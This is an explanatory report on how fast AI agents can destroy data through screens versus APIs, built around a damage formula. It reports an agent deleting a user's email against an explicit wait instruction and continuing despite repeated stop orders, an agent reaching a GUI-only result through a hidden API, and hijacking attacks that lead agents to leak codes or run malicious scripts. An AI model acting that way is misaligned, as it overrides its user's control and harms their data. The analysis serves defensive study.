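# How much damage AI agents can do through screens and through APIs: action rate, bulk operations and blast radius

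## How speed and scope set the damage an agent can do

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in other software, such as filing documents, booking meetings or updating a company's customer list. Most agents reach that software in one of two ways. A screen-operating agent uses the graphical interface made for people, receiving screenshots and sending back mouse clicks and keystrokes. An API-calling agent sends structured requests to an application programming interface (API), the set of commands that software offers to other programs. Agents that run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, work at about the same speed as API-calling agents.

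Deleting a customer record takes an agent fewer steps through an API than through a screen. In HubSpot, a customer database, an agent using the API sends one short message, a DELETE request with the customer's ID (HubSpot, *Archive a contact*). An agent using the screen, with the customer list already open, has to find the right row in a screenshot, click its tick box, click "Delete" and click again to confirm, usually with a new screenshot and a new decision by the model between clicks. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), a comparison from Microsoft, gives a similar example with a calendar. A single API call creates a one-hour meeting, while a graphical user interface (GUI) agent opens the web page, finds the day, fills in the fields and clicks to save.

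Either kind of agent can delete the wrong record because the model misreads the request or mistakes one customer for another. An attacker can also cause this by hijacking the agent, which means planting instructions that it follows in something it reads, such as an email, a file or a website. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes this weakness to the lack of clear separation between the developer's instructions and outside data, which reach the model as one combined input. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against an agent built on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

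### A formula for damage

Once an agent has started doing the wrong thing, a simple formula gives the number of objects (records, files, messages) that its owner loses:

damage = min(S, k × r × n × T) × (1 − u)

- S is the number of objects within the agent's reach. It measures the blast radius, meaning everything the agent could change or destroy with the access it holds.
- k is the number of objects that one action changes or deletes. It falls below one when a single deletion takes several clicks. In a bulk operation, one action affects many objects. HubSpot's *Archive a batch of contacts* describes a request that takes a whole list of customer IDs. Salesforce's *Delete Records Using sObject Collections* sets a ceiling of 200 records per request, and Micro Focus' *DELETE*, the manual page for a product that stores software defects, sets one of 5,000. The Micro Focus page also carries a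 warning: a delete request with no filter can remove every defect in the project.
- r is the action rate, the number of actions per second.
- n is the number of sessions that run in parallel.
- T is the time to stop, counted from the first wrong action until someone or something halts the agent. It has two parts, noticing and halting.
- u is the share of the lost objects that someone can restore. Delayed deletion raises it, by hiding data at once but destroying it only after a waiting period. HubSpot's users can restore an archived contact for 90 days, so u is close to one if anybody notices within that time. The same API has a separate request, which HubSpot's *Permanently delete a contact (GDPR-compliant)* describes, for which u is zero.

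The formula uses "min" because an agent cannot delete more than it can reach. It simplifies a good deal by treating every object as equally valuable and every action during T as wrong. Restoring data also does not always undo the harm. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of agents' actions, distinguishes technical reversibility (whether the bits can be restored) from practical reversibility, which concerns consequences in the world. For example, a company can recover a deleted email from a backup but cannot recall one that a customer has already read.

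Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, present a similar formula in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, based on how banks estimate loan losses. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. They scale severity by one minus "recoverability", which is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. The formula above leaves out the probability because it starts from the moment things go wrong. It also separates speed and stopping time, which Nagaraj and Lee include in the chance of timely detection.

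Nagaraj and Lee warn that the factors are not independent when there is an attacker. One attack can make harmful actions more likely, suppress the logs that would reveal them and widen the agent's privileges, all at once. In their simulation, the expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the factors' separate averages. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the direction of the effect matters more than its exact size. In the terms used here, a hijacker may lengthen T and enlarge S, so an estimate based on honest mistakes will be too low.

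### An example with 10,000 records

Suppose an agent with access to 10,000 customer records starts deleting the wrong ones. Nobody can restore them (u = 0), one session is running (n = 1), and ten minutes pass before someone stops the agent.

| Agent | k | r (per second) | Records lost in ten minutes | Time to delete all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-operating, three actions per record | 1/3 | 0.2 | 40 | about 42 hours |
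| API-calling, one record per request | 1 | 10 | 6,000 | about 17 minutes |
| API-calling, 1,000 records per request | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 second |

The rates are round figures, not measurements, but ten requests a second is a realistic ceiling for a commercial service. HubSpot allows an app from its marketplace 110 requests every ten seconds on each customer's account. Whether an agent approaches that ceiling depends on how it issues its calls. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an agent whose only tool sends one API request at a time. It needs another model turn for each record it changes, so the model's thinking time sets r. An agent with a shell can instead write a short loop to send the requests, so the model's thinking time hardly affects r.

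The single-record API agent does 150 times as much damage as the screen-operating agent because it acts 50 times as fast and needs one request per deletion instead of three clicks. Halving T to five minutes would halve the loss from both agents, but it would make no difference for the agent that deletes 1,000 records per request, which finishes in the first second.

Slowing down the bulk-deleting agent would not save the data either. At the screen-operating agent's pace of one action every five seconds, its ten requests would take 50 seconds. A screen-operating agent can also delete in bulk if the page has a "select all" button. Three clicks (select all, delete, confirm) would then empty the database in 15 seconds, even though only 40 records are lost at the same action rate in the table.

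Operators can also cap the terms directly. A rate limit caps the requests or changes allowed within a period, and the service refuses or delays any beyond it. Rate limits are often enforced with a token bucket, an allowance that refills at a steady pace. A quota caps the total an agent may do in a task, a day or an account, however slowly it works. HubSpot's *Increasing our API limits* gives professional subscribers a rate limit of 190 requests per ten seconds and a quota of 650,000 requests a day. Neither would protect the database in the example. At the maximum rate, an agent could make 11,400 requests in ten minutes, enough to delete every record one at a time, and the daily quota is 65 times the size of the database. A quota of 50 deleted records a day would limit the first day's loss to 50 records for every agent in the table, if the service counts records rather than requests.

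### The case for slowness

This section tests whether a low action rate limits damage by giving people time to notice problems. People have long relied on this when using manual tools. *The pace of feedback*, an essay from the software consultancy thoughtbot, compares a handsaw with a circular saw and explains that a handsaw cannot travel far along a crooked line before the carpenter sees the problem and stops.

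In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, the programmer Mario Zechner (2026) argues that human developers are a useful bottleneck. One person can put only so many errors into a program in a day, and usually suffers the consequences early enough to fix them. A group of coding agents has no such limit, so small errors pile up before anyone looks. Zechner proposes a daily cap on generated code, set by how much the developer can review. The same kind of cap would apply just as well to deletions.

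The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents' processes "can outpace human monitoring capability". It recommends isolating agents to limit the blast radius, and using rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones.

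Slowness limits the damage only if somebody is watching, though. The ten minutes in the example depend on the people around the agent, and a slower agent doesn't shorten them. If its user starts a task in the evening and looks again eight hours later, the screen-operating agent has deleted 1,920 records. Over a long weekend it deletes them all. Laurynas Adomaitis, writing for the Swedish research institute RISE, reports that a colleague can have seven agent terminals open in parallel, and that many people now work this way and check in only occasionally. In the formula, seven sessions multiply the damage rate by seven, and divided attention probably lengthens T as well.

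The argument also holds only if k is small, as the "select all" button shows, and if no single action in the task is ruinous. Losing 40 records out of 10,000 is tolerable only because no one record matters very much. But in one of CAISI's test attacks, the planted text told the agent to send a two-factor authentication code to a stranger, and in another it told the agent to download and run a malicious script. Each of these attacks needs to succeed only once. The attacker can then do further damage as fast as their own tools allow, regardless of the agent's action rate.

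Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this point, that no amount of spending on detection or reversibility can bring irreversible harm within a set limit, and that only prevention can. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This is true of an action that takes effect the moment the agent sends it, but not of one that waits for a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring such approval before an agent deletes critical records. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

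### The case against the screen

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, favor APIs on security. They point out that a developer can protect each API endpoint (each command the API offers) with its own authentication, access control or rate limit. An agent operating a screen may accidentally reach parts of the interface that perform privileged or destructive operations. Designers built those screens for human users, and detailed policies are hard to enforce on a stream of clicks.

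This argument concerns S and k in the formula. An API-calling agent with permission to read and update customer records, but not to delete them, cannot delete any at any speed. A screen-operating agent logged in as an ordinary employee can use every button that the employee can. The point is strong, but it concerns what a careful developer could set up, and the comparison contains no experiment on how developers actually set agents up. Permissions can also be restricted for a screen-operating agent. Where the software supports it, an administrator can give the agent its own account without the right to delete.

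*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, largely agrees with the Microsoft comparison. A service can check who sent a structured request, validate its contents and record it, while the meaning of a click depends on window layout, timing and hidden state. The review adds that a series of individually permitted calls can still produce a result nobody would have permitted. For example, an agent could make ten thousand authorized single deletions. A quota can limit the total, but access control can't because it checks each request separately.

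In their 2025 comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged screen-operating agents less reliable because they misread layouts and because errors build up over many steps. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) gave the same models the same tasks through both interfaces and found success rates within four points of each other, with the screen ahead in two of four competitions. Accidental clicks on the wrong button are therefore a weaker objection to screen-operating agents than they were in 2025. Greater accuracy does not protect against hijacking, because a hijacked agent presses the destructive button on purpose.

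The screen does have an advantage in T, because a person can catch the agent sooner. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that a screen-operating agent clicks and types where its user can see it, which makes its actions easier to observe and interpret. API-calling agents work out of the user's sight. The 2025 comparison, by a largely overlapping team, makes the same observation and adds that users can step in partway through. The researchers still consider the screen riskier in what an agent can touch.

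That visibility helps a person who has the agent's screen open. A monitoring program works better with API requests, which arrive as structured text that it can count and compare with a rule. Such a program could halt an agent in far less than ten minutes, but even that may be too late to stop a bulk deletion that finishes in one second, unless the program checks the request before it takes effect.

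A slow graphical interface also limits damage only while the agent keeps using it. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026), a study of how well software supports agents, describes a task in BookStack, a program for shared documentation. The task was to restore an earlier version of a page, which BookStack supported only through its graphical interface. An agent with administrator credentials got the same result through ordinary page-editing API calls. In other attempts, agents fetched the software's machine-readable list of API commands to look for a way to do the task. The study concludes that a graphical interface is not a safe boundary when there is a discoverable API beneath it.

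Developers have built the faster route into many agents, so those agents don't need to look for it. UFO, a Microsoft agent for Windows described in the 2025 comparison, uses an application's API whenever one is available and clicks only when there is none. For such a hybrid, the formula should use the r and k of the fastest route the agent's credentials allow.

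## How fast agents work through a screen and through an API

The example with 10,000 records assumed a screen-operating agent that acts once every five seconds. In timing tests from September 2026, a leading agent worked at almost exactly that rate, taking 0.21 actions a second. That is about ten times as fast as a leading agent in 2025, and agents could become much faster still, because developers can remove much of the remaining delay.

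### The loop behind each click

A screen-operating agent works in a loop. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task and a record of earlier steps. The model returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The program carries out that action with the mouse or keyboard, waits for the application to respond, and takes the next screenshot.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) is the first detailed study of where the time in this loop goes. It timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as LibreOffice and Chrome. At each step, a large model planned the action and a smaller one found the coordinates. After the action, the large model used a new screenshot to judge whether the action had worked, a stage called reflection. Planning and reflection took 75% to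 94% of the total time, depending on the application. Clicks and keystrokes took at most 2.3%.

The agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a typical user under 30 seconds. It slowed down as it worked because each model call included the history of all previous steps, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. It took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder, or about one step every 48 seconds (0.02 steps a second). At that pace, the screen agent in the earlier example would delete about four records in ten minutes instead of 40.

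### One action every five seconds

These figures are now out of date. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed current agents under uniform conditions. Earlier timings were hard to compare because each laboratory used its own machines and waiting times. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, ran every agent on the same kind of cloud virtual machine. They timed each agent from when it received its instruction until it finished or hit a limit, excluding the time taken to set up the desktop and check the result. The agents saw screenshots and could act on the desktop only through mouse and keyboard input. A program then scored the final state, with partial credit.

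To save time and money, the team ran 50 OSWorld tasks instead of the full set. They first dropped the tasks that depend on live websites, which left 295, then chose 50 on which a group of agents had shown the same pattern of scores as on all 295. When they left one agent out of the selection and used the 50 tasks to predict its results on all 295, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average for its score and by 31 seconds for its mean task time. The subset therefore represents speed less accurately than success.

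OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, scored 90.8% and took 89.5 seconds per task, averaged over five runs. The mean time varied by about two seconds between runs. The published human reference for the original 369 tasks is 72.4% and 112 seconds. The two sets of tasks differ, but there is no longer much reason to assume that an agent at a screen works more slowly than a person.

In those 89.5 seconds the agent carried out 19.1 actions, an action rate of 0.21 a second. It sent them in 5.9 batches. A batch is a group of actions that the agent sends together without looking at the screen in between, such as clicking a field, typing a name and pressing Enter. The agent made about three quick actions, then paused for about 13 seconds while the model worked. The researchers count a typed string of any length as one action. They also count deliberate waits, so some of the 19 actions changed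 nothing.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, settings and surrounding program. Dividing actions by time for a few of them shows how far the rate varies:

| Agent | Score | Seconds per task | Actions per task | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 90.8% | 89.5 | 19.1 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 87.6% | 85.9 | 23.8 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 91.6% | 127.1 | 20.0 | 0.16 |
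| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 65.8% | 100.1 | 45.3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 61.8% | 73.6 | 37.7 | 0.51 |
| GLM-5V Turbo, no reasoning | 57.8% | 752.4 | 21.5 | 0.03 |

The two agents with the highest action rates scored poorly. They took about twice as many actions per task as GPT-6 Astra and achieved less. A high action rate is therefore not a sign of competence, and a struggling agent may click faster than a capable one.

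The rate also stays about the same on long tasks. OSWorld 2.0 tasks took GPT-6 Astra ten times as long, but at the same low-effort setting it made 151 actions in 904 seconds, or 0.17 a second. The steep slowdown that Abhyankar and colleagues saw over 50 steps in 2025 has mostly disappeared.

### Which delays will last

In OSWorld's standard software, a click takes 2.5 seconds from the agent's command to the next screenshot. Two of those seconds are a fixed pause that gives the application time to respond. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that drops the pause and keeps the current picture of the screen in memory. There, a click takes 28 milliseconds, 25 of which are the gap between pressing and releasing the mouse button.

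This raised GPT-6 Astra's time per task from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, even though the desktop's own share of that time fell from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. Some screenshots arrived before the application had redrawn its window. In one case the agent opened a "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot without the dialog, and asked for another 5.8 seconds later. The number of batches per task rose from 5.9 to 8.2. The researchers attribute the slowdown to models not having trained on desktops that respond at different speeds. If so, it should disappear once developers train them on fast desktops.

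Batching actions already saves a lot of time. The team ran GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting twice, once normally and once with a rule that it must take a new screenshot after every action. It scored 91.6% both times, but took 127 seconds per task with batching (0.16 actions per second) and 183 seconds without (0.09 actions per second). However, Kimi K3 became slower with batched tool calls at one of its three effort settings. Batching is also less safe, because the agent cannot notice that its first click went wrong until the whole batch is over.

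The model itself accounted for most of GPT-6 Astra's 89.5 seconds. Asking a model to think less does not always make it faster. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that had failed. Generating the same thoughts faster would save time. Aggarwal and colleagues estimated how long tasks would take if every model produced 100 tokens (word fragments) a second. For GPT-6 Astra, which writes about 1,600 tokens per task, their method gives roughly 30 seconds per task and 0.65 actions a second.

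Small models can choose a step much faster than that. In *GUI-JEPA*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 8 billion parameters to operate phone apps and timed it on a single graphics processor. It took a median of 207 milliseconds to choose each step. Their own design, a sixteenth of the size, took 52 to 74 milliseconds because it scores the buttons and fields on the screen instead of writing out an answer. The smaller model was less accurate, picking the right step 61% of the time when given only the overall goal, compared with 71% for the larger one. With an instruction for each step, the figures were 84% and 91%.

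A model that takes 207 milliseconds to choose an action and 28 milliseconds to click would make about four actions a second, 20 times GPT-6 Astra's rate. This is an upper bound because Wang and colleagues tested single steps rather than whole tasks, and their times leave out capturing the screen and fetching the operating system's list of on-screen elements. Abhyankar and colleagues found that fetching that list alone took between 3 and 26 seconds on a desktop. Still, deleting one row after another requires little judgment, so it resembles the easier test, in which the model receives an instruction for each step.

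Larger models are also getting faster. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a control program for screen-operating agents. A planner still proposes each action, but the program avoids the long reasoning and reflection calls of earlier designs and their separate calls to find coordinates. With a model of 27 billion parameters, it cut the median delay by 85.5% compared with Agent S3, the successor to the agent in the 2025 study. The paper focuses on screens that change while the agent is choosing an action. In one test, the agent picked the right place to click on a moving balloon but missed by 84 pixels because the balloon had moved by the time it clicked. An inbox can shift in a similar way when a new message pushes every row down. Slowness is supposed to limit the damage from wrong clicks, but it also causes some of them.

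Of the delays in an agent's work, engineers have the least control over the application's own response time. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PastForward*, timed the full loop on a Samsung phone running a small model. Each step took 8.6 seconds of model time, plus 2.5 seconds for the app to react and settle. Even with an instant model, the rate on that phone would be only 0.4 steps a second. This limits how often an agent can look at the screen, but one that batches its actions can take several between looks.

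### Many desktops and repetitive work

An operator can make up for the slowness of one screen-operating agent by running many at once. At 0.21 actions a second each, 1,000 agents on separate desktops would perform about 210 actions a second. The single API-calling agent in the earlier example deleted ten records a second. Matching that rate at three actions per record would take about 140 desktops. The benchmark's own software runs desktops in parallel in the cloud, and the number is set in the command that starts a test.

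Cost limits this more than technology does. GPT-6 Astra costs $0.53 per task in model fees, so 1,000 desktops working continuously would cost about $21,000 an hour. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, they would cost about $3,100 an hour and make 158 actions a second. Few people would run up such a bill by accident. But if a company already runs hundreds of agents for its normal work and they all read the same faulty instruction or planted text, they go wrong together, and n in the damage formula is in the hundreds from the first second.

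The figure of 0.21 may also understate the pace of a mistake that repeats itself. OSWorld's tasks are deliberately varied, and in most of them the agent has to find its way around an unfamiliar document, whereas an agent that deletes a thousand similar records has to work out the procedure only once. Park and colleagues' system exploits this kind of repetition by storing what the model wrote in earlier runs and proposing the same words again, which the model can confirm in one pass. While an app is still reacting, the system also predicts the next screen and starts work on the next step. On phones and other small devices, this made steps 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast without lowering the success rate, and the benefit grew as the stored history grew.

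Repetitive work also suits large batches of inputs. The agent in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* could send up to 16 inputs in one batch. If GPT-6 Astra sent 16 inputs per batch and still took 15 seconds per batch, it would make about one action a second, five times its benchmark rate.

In the speed tests, GPT-6 Astra successfully cleaned up a column of movie titles in a spreadsheet in all five runs, but its speed depended on the method. In one run it entered formulas row by row, using seven batches and 97 seconds. In another it selected all 28 cells, filled them with one formula and saved the file, using two batches and 40 seconds. Because a single entry changed all 28 cells in that run, k was 28, even though the agent worked only through the screen.

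Some agents can also write code that controls the mouse and keyboard. One version of Kimi K3 could put many actions in a single block of code, and at one setting it averaged 114 actions per task in nine batches. With the fast input software, a loop in such code could click about 36 times a second if the application kept up. The model's thinking time would then slow the agent no more than it slows one that sends API requests from a script.

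### One admin panel, worked both ways

The best way to measure the difference between screens and APIs is to give an agent the same job through both. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* describes one such test, on an admin panel for managing customers, orders and product reviews. The agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews, and mark the most recent pending order as delivered. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did this once through the screen, using the open-source tool browser-use, and once by calling the functions behind the panel's buttons.

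The API-calling agent finished in 19.7 seconds and made 8 calls in each of its five trials. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, also needed 8 calls and took 7.7 seconds. The screen-operating agent failed at first. It accepted only one of the four pending reviews because it never scrolled down to the other three. Reflex then rewrote the task as 14 numbered instructions that named the menus, tabs and fields to use. With these instructions, the agent succeeded in all three trials, taking an average of 53 steps and 1,003 seconds, with times ranging from 749 to 1,257 seconds.

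The API route was 51 times as fast as the screen route, which the damage formula helps to explain. The API agent made 0.41 calls a second and the screen agent took 0.05 steps a second, so the API agent's action rate was about eight times as high. The screen agent also needed six to seven times as many actions for the same result, which is a difference in k. Each agent changed five records (four reviews and one order). At these speeds, including search time, an agent would make about 150 changes in ten minutes through the API and three through the screen.

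Reflex has a commercial interest in this result. It makes a framework for building web applications, and the test showcases the latest version's ability to generate an API from an application automatically. The company published its code and data, so others can repeat the test. The screen-operating agent took 19 seconds per step, which was slow by the standards of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort averaged about 6 seconds per batch in the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues.

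Reflex also argues that better models will not reduce the number of steps, because the interface determines it. The spreadsheet task counts against this, since the same model finished it in anything from two to seven batches. The difference in what each agent can see does seem likely to last. The API's reply showed that the agent was looking at page 1 of 4, while the screenshot contained only the rows that fitted on the screen. A screen agent that wrongly set out to reject every review would therefore have missed three of the four. This would have limited the damage by chance, and the 14-step walkthrough would have removed that limit.

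### Closer results on desktop tasks

A much larger comparison found a far smaller gap in speed. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, from spreadsheets to audio editing. One group worked through the screen. The other worked through the command-line interface (CLI), using a library of ready-made commands for each program. Both groups had the same instructions, starting files and automated checks of their results. The rules barred the CLI group from editing files directly or writing code to get around the command library.

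The fastest agent running shell commands took 188 seconds per task, and the most successful screen-operating agent took 456. Those two used different models, however. The gap is narrower for the three models that worked both ways:

| Model | Screen: seconds per task | Screen: tasks passed | Commands: seconds per task | Commands: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 456 | 59.1% | 254 | 24.3% |
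| Claude Opus 4.7 | 346 | 55.9% | 249 | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 245 | 49.1% | 209 | 25.2% |

Commands were 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as clicks, far below Reflex's factor of 51. The comparison is rough because the agents running commands completed at most about half as many tasks. The gap is most likely small because most of these tasks involve one drawing or document rather than a long list of records. The agent also has to wait for the model before each command, as it does before each click, so commands may bring only a modest gain unless the agent uses bulk operations or a script.

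Screen-operating agents passed more tasks largely because of gaps in the command library, whose commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the checking programs looked for. In a sample of 80 failures by the best agent running commands, Zhou and colleagues traced 94% to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. After they repaired the library, that agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, compared with 59.1% for the best screen-operating agent. They treat 69.3% as a ceiling because they used the checking programs to find what needed repair. Gaps in the library also limit the mistakes an agent can make through it. For example, the agent cannot run a deletion command if the library does not have one.

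Where the API is complete, agents now succeed about equally often through a screen and through an API. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* compared the two routes on 729 tasks in three business systems, including ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests. For three of the four models, the success rates of agents in a web browser and agents calling the API from a terminal were within about a percentage point of each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, succeeded on 72.2% of tasks in the browser and 72.7% through the API. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better through the API, at 77.5% against 68.9%. The browser agents did not rely on the screen alone, because they also received a text description of each page and could run code in it. Even so, the result fits the earlier finding from *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*.

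Since the success rates are equal, a company will choose between the two routes on cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3.29 per task in the browser and $0.56 in the terminal. An operator who keeps an agent on the screen because it works more slowly there may pay several times as much for the same work, and the saving from switching is much easier to see than the added risk.

### Agents that can choose either route

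Many new agents can work through both screens and APIs. In *CUA-Master* (2026), an agent can switch between clicks and shell commands, using whichever suits the next step. The agent in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) can mix the two within a single batch of actions. *PhoneHarness* (2026), a system for operating phones, tells its agent to use a reliable command or structured tool call where one exists, and to work through the screen only when necessary.

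The evidence is mixed on whether agents with access to both a screen and an API choose the faster route. If they always did, a slow screen would give no protection. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a browser and a terminal for 330 ServiceNow tasks and was advised to prefer the terminal for work on data, but it made 82% of its calls through the browser. On tasks that involved filtering a list, it used 30 to 50 browser calls for work that the terminal agent did in a few API calls, and it often ran out of turns.

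That figure is less reassuring than it looks, partly because browser work takes more calls per task, so counting calls exaggerates the browser's share. The agent also chose by type of task, using the terminal almost exclusively for creating records, such as new users and change requests, and the browser for nearly everything else. Creating records is more like the deletion example than reading a chart or sorting a list is.

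Specially trained agents divide the work in a similar way. The agent in *HybridCUA* (2026) used shell commands for 84% of its steps in file and system-settings tasks, but used the graphical interface for 74% of its steps in Chrome tasks. It chose shell commands, the faster method, mainly where they gave direct access to files, which is also where a single command can delete the most.

More capable models seem to benefit more from having both the terminal and the browser. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks with both, compared with 79.1% using the terminal alone and 77.6% using the browser alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the combination. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but developers are working to make agents better at combining the two routes. *CUA-Universe* (2026), for example, is a training environment built for this purpose.

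The 0.21 actions a second came from GPT-6 Astra running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex has its own shell on a separate machine, so the prompt had to tell the model to reach the test desktop only through the channel for screenshots and input.

Mixing the two routes also weakens the screen's other advantage, which is that a person can watch the agent work. *ClawGUI* (2026) describes an assistant that uses commands where it can and the screen elsewhere, and acknowledges that users cannot observe command-line operations or intervene in them. The agent in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* runs its commands in the background, without opening a terminal window. Someone watching the desktop would see the cursor moving slowly and would have no sign that a command had emptied a folder between two clicks.

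## Emptying a mailbox by clicks, by select-all and by API

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an AI agent had been deleting her email and that she could not stop it from her phone. Fortune (2026) reported that the post drew close to 10 million views. The agent worked by typed commands, but an agent limited to clicks could have deleted far more in the same time through Gmail's ordinary web page.

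### What happened to Yue's inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer (a Mac mini, in her case) and takes instructions by chat message. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to".

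The agent lost that instruction because the inbox was large. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The same workflow had run without trouble for weeks on Yue's small test inbox. Her real inbox triggered compaction, and the summary left out the rule about waiting for approval, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

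When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This doesn't necessarily contradict her explanation, because she had just repeated the rule in her question and the agent could have given that answer without any trace of the original. Yue was not sure of the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that before the incident she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she told a questioner she might have missed one.

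The agent used shell commands rather than a screen. Willison (2026), a programmer who described Yue's screenshots on his blog, quotes commands to gog, a command-line tool that sends requests to the Gmail API. In one comment, the agent proposed a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than February 15 except mail on its keep list.

Afterwards the agent told Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the number deleted at over 200. The agent's count includes archived mail, which leaves the inbox but stays in the account. The length of the run is also uncertain, because Yue messaged the agent from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m., but it was working before the first message and continued after the last. If it removed between 200 and 900 emails in three to ten minutes, it averaged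 between one email every three seconds and five emails a second.

Yue first asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Futurism's *Safety Last* places the agent's comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old" after the second order. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it.

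OpenClaw had a built-in stop command, but it responded only to one-word messages. Tests in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* show that the earlier version recognized "stop", "abort" and "wait", among others, so "stop" on its own at 6:00 would probably have worked. Within days the project added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to release notes from OpenClaw (2026).

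Yue probably lost little mail permanently, because Gmail keeps trashed mail for 30 days. Neither Windows Central nor The Daily Star reports what she restored, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the event only as an attempted deletion.

Narrowing the agent's permissions would have helped more than slowing it down. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make without being able to change anything. Google's *Method: users.messages.list* lists a read-only permission among those that let a program search a mailbox. With only that permission, the agent could not have trashed any messages, no matter which instructions it forgot.

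### Clicking through 50,000 messages

Suppose an agent wrongly decides to trash all 50,000 messages in a mailbox. Gmail's web page lists conversations (a message and its replies), so for simplicity assume each message is its own conversation.

The slowest way to empty a mailbox on a screen is to delete one message at a time. Gmail shows a bin icon when the pointer is over a row, and one click on it moves the conversation to the trash. At GPT-6 Astra's measured rate of 0.21 actions a second, 50,000 clicks would take about 66 hours. The agent would trash 38 emails in the three minutes covered by Yue's messages. Each deletion moves the next row up to the same spot, so the agent could speed up by sending clicks in large batches. At one click a second, the job would take 14 hours.

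Gmail also has a tick box above the list that selects every conversation on the page, normally 50. Ticking it and clicking "Delete" takes two actions, so the agent would need 2,000 actions to clear the mailbox this way, which would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The agent can also delete all the search results at once. When a user ticks that box above a list of search results, Gmail offers a link that extends the selection to every conversation matching the search, including those on later pages. The agent ticks the box, clicks the link, clicks "Delete" and confirms. With the search results already open, these four clicks take 19 seconds. Google's servers may take longer to move 50,000 messages, but the agent has nothing more to do. If it had started when Yue first asked what was going on, it would have made its last click before she sent her next message.

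In the damage formula, k is now 12,500 messages per action, compared with 1 for the bin icon. Even at one click a minute, the agent would empty the mailbox in four minutes.

Yue's agent could have applied most of its "nuclear option" in the same way. Gmail's search box and API accept searches in the same format, including dates, so one line of text is enough in either to search for everything in the inbox from before February 15. Sparing the mail on the keep list would have taken more work.

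### The same mailbox through the Gmail API

The Gmail API limits speed with quota units. Each request costs a certain number of units, depending on its type, and an app can spend 6,000 units a minute on each user's account. From the current prices published by Google, anyone can work out the highest speed that the quota allows:

messages per minute = (6,000 ÷ units per request) × messages per request

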